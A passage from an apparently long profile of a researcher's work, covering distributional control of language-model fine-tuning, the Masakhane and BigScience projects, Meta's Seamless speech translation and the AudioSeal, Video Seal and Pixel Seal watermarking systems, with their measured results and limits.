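where *r* is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak and colleagues proved that the best possible π is proportional to *a*(*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*)/β). This is the formula for distributional control with *r*/β in place of λφ.

They argue that reinforcement learning can't express a target such as 50% women, because a reward applies to one text at a time. The difference seems narrower under their own theorem. In the earlier example, a reward of 1 for each biography of a woman and a β of about 0.46 would give the same ideal distribution. Reinforcement learning lacks a way to find that β, and estimating the λs provides one.

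The methods also differ in the direction of the KL divergence. DPG minimises *D*(*p*, π), which is large if π gives very low probability to texts that are likely under *p*. Penalised reinforcement learning minimises *D*(π, *p*), which is large if π produces texts that are very unlikely under *p*, but can stay small even if π leaves out many likely ones. This helps to explain why reinforcement learning tends to produce less varied text.

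Korbak and colleagues admit that DPG shares a weakness with reinforcement learning: its training steps vary a lot from one batch of texts to the next. In the example, the weights start at 9 and 1, so training raises the probability of every sampled text, though by different amounts. Even when π has reached *p*, every text still has a weight of 1.8, and the resulting changes cancel out only on average. To reduce this variation, they borrow a technique from reinforcement learning and subtract a baseline equal to *Z* from each weight. The weights then start at 7.2 and −0.8, and all become zero when π reaches *p*.

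The gain was large for small batches. With 256 texts per batch, the model with the baseline needed a million samples to include "amazing" in half of its outputs. The model without the baseline never reached half.

### What became of the approach

The work continued at Naver, mostly without Elsahar. Kruszewski, Rozen and Dymetman (2023) packaged the techniques in *disco*, a toolkit for other researchers. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (2023) extended DPG to other measures of distance, so users can choose the trade-off between meeting the target and keeping variety. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, one of these measures, often did much better than the original method's KL divergence, which suggests that part of the early shortfall came from the choice of measure.

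*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves that a model writing word by word generally can't match the ideal distribution exactly. Its method trains a model to approximate that distribution, then discards every output that doesn't meet a strict requirement. This guarantees that the remaining outputs meet the requirement, but wastes some generation. It works better than discarding outputs from the model without this training, which might almost never meet the requirement.

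Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, later applied the formula *a*(*x*)*b*(*x*) to mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. The value of *b* is 1 if the proof is correct and 0 otherwise, so the ideal model gives only correct proofs, in the same relative proportions as the original model. Keeping the variety of proofs matters because a hard theorem may require an unusual one. The team trained a model on about 10,000 problems and tested it on 200 others, with 256 attempts at each.

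A setting called α moves training between the two directions of KL divergence. Near the reinforcement-learning end, the model succeeded on a single attempt about as often as models trained with rival methods, but it could no longer solve some hard problems within 256 attempts. At α = 0.25, it was less reliable on a single attempt but solved more problems within 256 attempts than models trained with any other method tested, and it failed on only three problems that the original model could solve. Kruszewski and colleagues tested only one base model and one kind of task, so it is unclear how well the results carry over to other tasks, such as writing software.

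Outside Naver, the DPG algorithm has been taken up more widely than the idea of setting target percentages. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes DPG and credits it to Parshakova's 2019 paper and a 2024 paper by Zhao and colleagues. *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (2026) still addresses the original problem, covering fine-tuning for chosen distributions of gender, race and sentiment. Its gender targets include the real shares of women in British and American occupations and an even split. Choosing between them means deciding whether a model should reflect the world as it is or present a more equal one, which the mathematics does not determine.

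### Masakhane and African languages

While at Naver, Elsahar also took part in Masakhane, a volunteer effort to build machine translation for African languages. According to *Masakhane* (2020), the effort began at the 2019 Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine-learning school, and recruited partly through AfricaNLP, an ICLR workshop on African languages. Within a year it had more than 400 participants from at least 20 countries.

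Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues (2020) described the results in *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation*. Elsahar is one of nearly fifty named authors, listed in reverse alphabetical order of first name, so the order doesn't show what Elsahar contributed. The Wikimedia Foundation gave the paper its research award in 2021.

Of the papers Elsahar co-wrote in these years, this one also gives the clearest statement of a view on underserved languages. Nekoto and colleagues argued in October 2020 that these languages lack researchers as well as data. In 2018, only five of the 2,695 institutional affiliations at the five main language-processing conferences were African. Outsiders who gather data in a language they can't read may not notice that it is faulty, and methods from rich countries may need more computing power than local researchers have. The paper also describes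 a vicious circle in which a language with little online content attracts few users, so few people add more. It cites Elsahar's earlier paper with Kaffee on Wikipedia summaries for this point.

Masakhane let speakers of African languages take part at every stage. It required no qualifications and provided tutorials that ran on free online computers. A Namibian participant held sessions with Damara speakers to collect phrases about clothing, songs and prayers, and a translator at South Africa's parliament helped a programmer access the parliament's multilingual records. The project published 46 translation benchmarks, including ones from English into 39 African languages.

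Eleven volunteers also corrected 707 machine translations of a COVID-19 survey and of TED talks. Most of the models had learned from JW300, a collection of religious texts, so this tested them on unfamiliar subjects. The scores below are BLEU, the measure of word overlap used for Elsahar's question generator, where higher is better:

| Language | Training sentences | Religious text | COVID-19 survey, corrected | TED talks, corrected |
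|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dendi | 6,937 | 22.3 | 0.3 | – |
| Igbo | 414,467 | 34.9 | 11.9 | 33.7 |
| Yoruba | 415,100 | 38.6 | 85.9 | 49.2 |
| Shona | 712,455 | 30.8 | 31.3 | – |
| Swahili | 875,558 | 48.9 | – | 60.5 |

The Dendi model scored respectably on religious text but was almost useless as a translator. Nekoto and colleagues conclude that the religious scores generally made the models look better than they were, with Yoruba the only exception, but Shona and Swahili also scored higher after correction. The two sets of scores are hard to compare in any case, because a corrected translation stays close to the machine's wording if the volunteer changes little. Most languages had a single evaluator, so Yoruba's 85.9 may partly reflect a lenient one. The study is more convincing as evidence that volunteers could organise such a test within ten days, for languages where nobody had done it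 before.

### BigScience

BigScience had a similar open structure but produced a much larger model, BLOOM. It came out in 2022 with 176 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and covers 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. The BLOOM paper groups its hundreds of authors by task, and Elsahar and Kruszewski are both in the training data group.

Elsahar was also one of about twenty authors on each of two more specialised BigScience papers, which are better evidence of individual involvement than a paper with hundreds of authors. One describes a catalogue of possible sources of text. Volunteers filled it in at public events, recording where each source came from and who held the rights to it before anyone collected the text. The languages included Arabic, the subject of Elsahar's first datasets, and Niger-Congo languages such as Yoruba, Igbo and Swahili. The other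 paper covers the design of the model. BigScience had about a million hours of graphics processor time, enough for only one full-size training run, so the team first compared designs and training texts on much smaller models.

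## What has Elsahar worked on at Meta FAIR?

At Meta's FAIR laboratory, Elsahar moved from multilingual text to multilingual speech, working on two 2023 translation systems, SeamlessM4T and Seamless. Seamless could preserve a speaker's vocal style in another language, which helps conversation but could also enable impersonation, so Elsahar led research on a watermark to make its output recognisable. That watermark developed into AudioSeal. Elsahar and many of the same colleagues then extended the approach to video and images.

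### Speech translation

Speech translators used to chain together three programs that transcribed the speech, translated the text and read the translation aloud, so early mistakes carried through to the later steps. *SeamlessM4T* (Barrault, Chung and colleagues, 2023) replaced the chain with a single model. It translates speech from about 100 languages into English, and from English into speech in 35 languages or text in 95. On a standard test of translating speech into English text, it scored 4.2 BLEU points higher than the best earlier single model, an improvement of about 20%. It also had a gender bias, matching masculine reference translations about 10% better than feminine ones when the English sentence left gender open.

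Elsahar is in the first group of authors, but that group is listed alphabetically, so it shows little about who did what. The contribution list in *Seamless* (Barrault, Chung and colleagues, 2023) credits Elsahar with "semantic data alignment" and names Elsahar as research lead for watermarking.

Data alignment here means pairing recordings with translations of what the speaker says. Software turns spoken and written sentences into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and then looks for close matches across languages. The Seamless team added 114,800 hours of speech matched this way. As with T-REx, accepting some errors made a much larger collection possible.

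Seamless includes an improved SeamlessM4T, a second model that starts translating before the speaker has finished, and SeamlessExpressive, which keeps the speaker's vocal style, pace and pauses in translations into and out of English. The team had interviewed 34 immigrants in the United States about translation tools, and 29 of them wanted translations to preserve their tone and voice. The same feature could help someone impersonate a relative on the phone, and Barrault and colleagues name voice phishing and deepfakes as risks. Their main technical safeguard was a watermark, SeamlessWM, which Elsahar developed with Pierre Fernandez and Robin San Roman.

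The usual alternative to watermarking is a classifier trained to distinguish real speech from generated speech. The team tried one on Voicebox, a speech generator, and it separated ordinary recordings from generated ones perfectly. Its accuracy dropped to between 70% and 91% when the real recordings had also passed through software that rebuilds the sound, probably because it had learned to recognise traces of such software. SeamlessWM made no mistakes in either test. The comparison favours watermarking, though, because every generated clip had a watermark and no real clip did. A forger can choose a generator that adds no watermark, and a classifier might still detect that speech, but a watermark detector can't.

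### How AudioSeal works

San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking*, turned SeamlessWM into AudioSeal, which they presented at the ICML conference. San Roman, Fernandez and Elsahar contributed equally. AudioSeal consists of two neural networks, a generator and a detector. If *s* is the original recording and *δ* is the signal from the generator, the watermarked recording is simply

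*s*(watermarked) = *s* + *δ*

A second of sound contains 16,000 samples, each a single number. The generator produces a small change for every sample, and the detector later gives every sample a score between 0 and 1. The two networks learn together on one-second clips:

1. The generator adds its signal to a clip.
2. Software picks five short windows that cover up to half the clip. In most of them it takes the watermark out again by restoring the original sound, inserting silence or inserting part of another recording.
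3. It then edits the clip as a user might, for example by adding echo or noise, filtering out some frequencies, slowing it down or compressing it. Edits that the detector handles badly come up more often.
4. The detector scores every sample. Training adjusts both networks so that the scores approach 1 where the watermark remains and 0 everywhere else.

The second step makes detection local. Earlier detectors were mostly trained on recordings with a watermark throughout, so they did not learn to find where one stopped. AudioSeal is trained on many examples of these boundaries, so it can identify a few altered words in a long genuine recording.

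Compression complicates the third step. Training depends on calculating how a tiny change in the watermark would affect the detector's score, which MP3 software doesn't allow. The team therefore gives the detector the real compressed sound but calculates the adjustment as if compression had changed nothing. This approximation works well enough in practice.

A louder watermark is easier to detect and also easier to hear. SeamlessWM limited its strength overall, whereas AudioSeal takes advantage of auditory masking, the tendency of a sound to hide a quieter one that occurs at the same moment and in the same range of frequencies. Software splits the speech and the watermark into frequency bands and short stretches of time. For each piece it calculates

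*l* = loudness of the watermark − loudness of the speech

The penalty in training is Σ softmax(*l*) · *l*, where softmax turns the differences *l* into weights that add up to 1 and gives the largest difference the most weight. If the watermark is 20 decibels quieter than the speech in one piece and 23 in another, the first piece gets 95% of the weight. Training therefore concentrates on the pieces where a listener would notice the watermark first. Several other penalties discourage audible changes, including one from a network trained to spot watermarked sound.

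AudioSeal can also hide a 16-bit message, enough to distinguish 65,536 versions of a speech generator. AudioSeal's watermark generator has learned two lists of numbers for each bit, one for 0 and one for 1. It adds up the 16 lists that match the message and feeds the sum into its middle layers. The detector has 16 extra outputs that read the bits back. Because these are separate from the detection score, the detector can still recognise a watermark when some of the message is unreadable.

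### How well AudioSeal works

San Roman and colleagues compared AudioSeal with WavMark, a 2023 method that hides 32 bits in each second of sound. They used 10,000 clips with a watermark and 10,000 without, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. They made most of the edits to the clips harsher than those used in training.

| Edit | AudioSeal | WavMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| MP3 compression | 100% | 100% |
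| 25% faster | 99% | 50% |
| White noise | 91% | 50% |
| High frequencies removed | 99% | 50% |
| Low frequencies removed | 61% | 100% |
| Average of all 15 tests | 96% | 85% |

The two methods fail under opposite kinds of edits because WavMark puts its signal in the high frequencies, while AudioSeal avoids both the highest and the lowest. The results also depend heavily on how harsh the edits are. In the Seamless paper, WavMark still scored 99% after a filter removed the high frequencies.

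These accuracy figures somewhat overstate how well both methods would work in practice, because the team set the detection threshold for each edit to the value that gave the best result. A platform doesn't know how somebody has edited a clip, and it has to keep false alarms very low. San Roman and colleagues give the example of a platform that receives a billion clips a day. If one genuine clip in 1,000 triggers the detector, staff have a million clips a day to review.

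Another of their experiments held false alarms to that rate and required the detector both to recognise edited five-second clips and to identify which version of the generator had made them. With 10,000 possible versions, AudioSeal did both for 56.4% of clips and WavMark for 54.4%. AudioSeal attributed 11.8% of its detections to the wrong version, against 4.0% for WavMark. These figures imply that AudioSeal detected only about 64% of the edited clips. That is probably a better indication of how it would perform on a large platform than the 96% in the table. The 64% figure is also hard to reconcile with the paper's introduction, which describes attribution among 1,000 versions as almost perfect.

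AudioSeal's advantage in localisation is much clearer. The team put one watermarked second into a ten-second clip, then divided the overlap between the detected and true watermarked sections by the total time the two covered. A perfect score is 1. AudioSeal scored 0.99 and WavMark 0.35, about what a detector would get for marking three seconds that included the correct one. WavMark examines one second of audio at a time, shifts by a twentieth of a second and repeats. This also makes it slow, especially when there is no watermark. AudioSeal needs only one pass and was 485 times faster on recordings without a watermark. Most uploads to a social network would have no watermark, so speed may matter as much as accuracy.

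Judging by the signal-to-noise figures, AudioSeal's watermark has about 17 times the power of WavMark's. Listeners still rated AudioSeal's recordings at 77.1 out of 100 and WavMark's at 71.5, compared with 80.5 for untouched recordings. The margins of error are six or seven points, so the test supports the claim that AudioSeal sounds no worse than WavMark, but not that it sounds better. Faziludeen, Sankar and colleagues, a group of Irish and American engineers, later called AudioSeal the most advanced watermarking algorithm for generated speech.

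### Video Seal

Video is harder to watermark than still images because a few minutes of film contain thousands of large frames, and video compression discards much of the fine detail that could hold a watermark. To reduce computation, *Video Seal* (Fernandez, Elsahar and colleagues, 2024) shrinks a frame to 256 by 256 pixels, calculates a watermark for the small version, then enlarges the watermark and adds it to the full-size frame. It copies the same watermark onto the next three frames. An extractor reads a 96-bit message from each frame and averages the readings over the clip.

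The team ran real video compression during training and used the same approximation for it as AudioSeal. Near the end of training, they froze the embedder, the network that adds the watermark, and trained only the extractor. This improved message extraction without making the watermark more visible.

After a combination of edits to photographs, Video Seal recovered 91% of the bits. Watermark Anything, another Meta system, recovered 86%, and TrustMark recovered 53%, barely more than chance. On videos with crops, rotations and similar changes, Video Seal recovered 85% and Watermark Anything 81%. With compression alone, Video Seal also recovered 85%, but TrustMark recovered 87% and CIN, an older image method, 90%. Video Seal's main gain was therefore in surviving changes of shape and combinations of edits, which is closer to what happens when people repost a video.

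Fernandez and Elsahar shared first authorship, with Zeki Yalniz and Alexandre Mourachko as co-authors. Fernandez is Elsahar's most regular collaborator at Meta and worked on every watermarking project from SeamlessWM to Pixel Seal. As a doctoral student at FAIR, he wrote the thesis *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025). Elsahar has also worked repeatedly with Tuan Tran, Tom Sander and Mourachko.

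### Pixel Seal and later work

The first version of Video Seal left small blobs in plain areas such as sky, a flaw that its quality scores didn't reflect. One of the most common measures of image quality averages the error over all pixels, so a few obvious blobs can score better than a faint change spread over the whole picture. Souček, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) set out to fix this in *Pixel Seal*, on which Elsahar is third of eight authors.

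Video Seal's training penalized average pixel error. Pixel Seal drops this penalty and relies on a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish watermarked images from originals while the embedder is trained to make them harder to distinguish. A separate calculation keeps the watermark mostly to edges and textured areas, where people are less likely to see it.

The team also starts training differently, because many training runs end with the model adding no watermark at all, which is the easiest way to make one invisible. They begin with a strong, plainly visible watermark. Once the extractor can read it, they turn on the discriminator and gradually reduce the watermark to a fifth of its strength. When they skipped the strong start, the extractor recovered 50% of the bits, no better than chance.

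They tested the result on 1,000 AI-generated images. The edits combined a crop, a change of brightness and JPEG compression. A visibility score of 1 means that 75% of observers would notice a difference from the original:

| Method | Message length | Bits recovered after combined edits | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrustMark-P | 100 bits | 52% | 0.19 |
| InvisMark | 94 bits | 94% | 0.26 |
| Video Seal, first version | 96 bits | 74% | 1.07 |
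| Video Seal 1.0 | 256 bits | 69% | 0.45 |
| Pixel Seal | 256 bits | 91% | 0.34 |

Pixel Seal is a large improvement on both versions of Video Seal, but InvisMark did slightly better on both measures. Pixel Seal carries a longer message than InvisMark, and it recovered more of the bits after geometric edits such as cropping (95%, compared with 77%). The visibility scores are predictions from a model trained on an internal Meta study, not the reactions of people who looked at these images.

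The paper presents removing the pixel-error penalty as its central idea, but this change played a modest role in its experiments. Restoring a small penalty barely changed the watermark's visibility (0.41 instead of 0.44 on a set of photographs), while a large one stopped the model from learning any watermark. Dropping the penalty therefore mostly saves developers from having to tune a setting that is easy to get wrong. Removing the discriminator raised visibility to 0.96, and removing the map of edges and textures raised it to 1.34.

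For video, Pixel Seal averages some of the embedder's internal calculations over neighbouring frames but works out the final details separately for each frame. This avoids the ghostly traces that Video Seal could leave when it copied a watermark onto a moving scene. Pixel Seal recovered 70% of the watermark's bits from AI-generated videos after a combination of edits.

Whether 70% is good depends on the purpose. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025), an outside evaluation, notes that neither Pixel Seal nor Video Seal comes with a recommended detection threshold. It uses 148 matching bits out of 256, or 57.8%, which an unmarked file would reach by chance about 1% of the time. A platform would want far fewer false alarms. Reducing them to one in a million requires a threshold of about 65%. A typical result of 70% still passes, but because that figure is an average, many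 videos could fall below the threshold.

Reading an unknown message is much harder than checking for a known one. If 30% of the bits are wrong at random, 256 bits can carry at most about 30 bits of reliable information. Pixel Seal could then often confirm that a heavily edited video contains a known watermark, but it would have trouble recovering a long identification number.

All of these systems add the watermark to finished media, so anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can skip that step. Elsahar's 2026 paper *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* instead covers watermarking the compressed representation in which many generators build an image before converting it to pixels. A watermark added at that stage can become part of the generator, which makes it harder to omit.

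### Open tools and secret detectors

San Roman and colleagues also studied deliberate attempts to defeat AudioSeal, their own watermark. Someone with access to the detector could raise its error rate by around 80% and keep the sound quality high. Without that access, attackers had to damage the recording noticeably to get a smaller effect. They concluded that developers can publish their training code but should keep the detector's parameters confidential.

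FAIR has often done the opposite. The Seamless team released its detector in November 2023, two months before the AudioSeal paper gave this advice. A year later, Fernandez and colleagues published Video Seal's code and trained models, under the permissive MIT licence according to The Decoder's *Meta releases AI video watermarking model that survives common edits*. They complained that fair comparison was impossible because no earlier video watermarking model was public. The advice and the releases are compatible if the public models are for research and each company trains a private version for its own products.

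Meta seems to keep the watermarking in its products confidential. *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) reports that Meta says it puts an invisible watermark in its generated images but doesn't share the detector. *Watermarking Without Standards* adds that the company hasn't documented its methods for images and video, so the paper's evaluators tested Pixel Seal as a stand-in. It is therefore unclear how much of Elsahar's published work Facebook and Instagram use. Secrecy protects the watermark, but it also prevents journalists and election officials from checking suspicious files themselves.

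Elsahar and co-authors make limited claims for watermarking as a policy. Barrault and colleagues call the Seamless watermark one solution among several and ask for public education, scam prevention and industry standards. The AudioSeal paper warns that governments could use watermarks to watch dissidents, and that companies could use them to identify whistleblowers. AudioSeal's watermark carries 16 bits, which were meant to identify a model version. Pixel Seal's carries 256, and Souček and colleagues list verifying who first uploaded an image among the uses of watermarking. This makes the warning about whistleblowers more pressing than it was in 2024.
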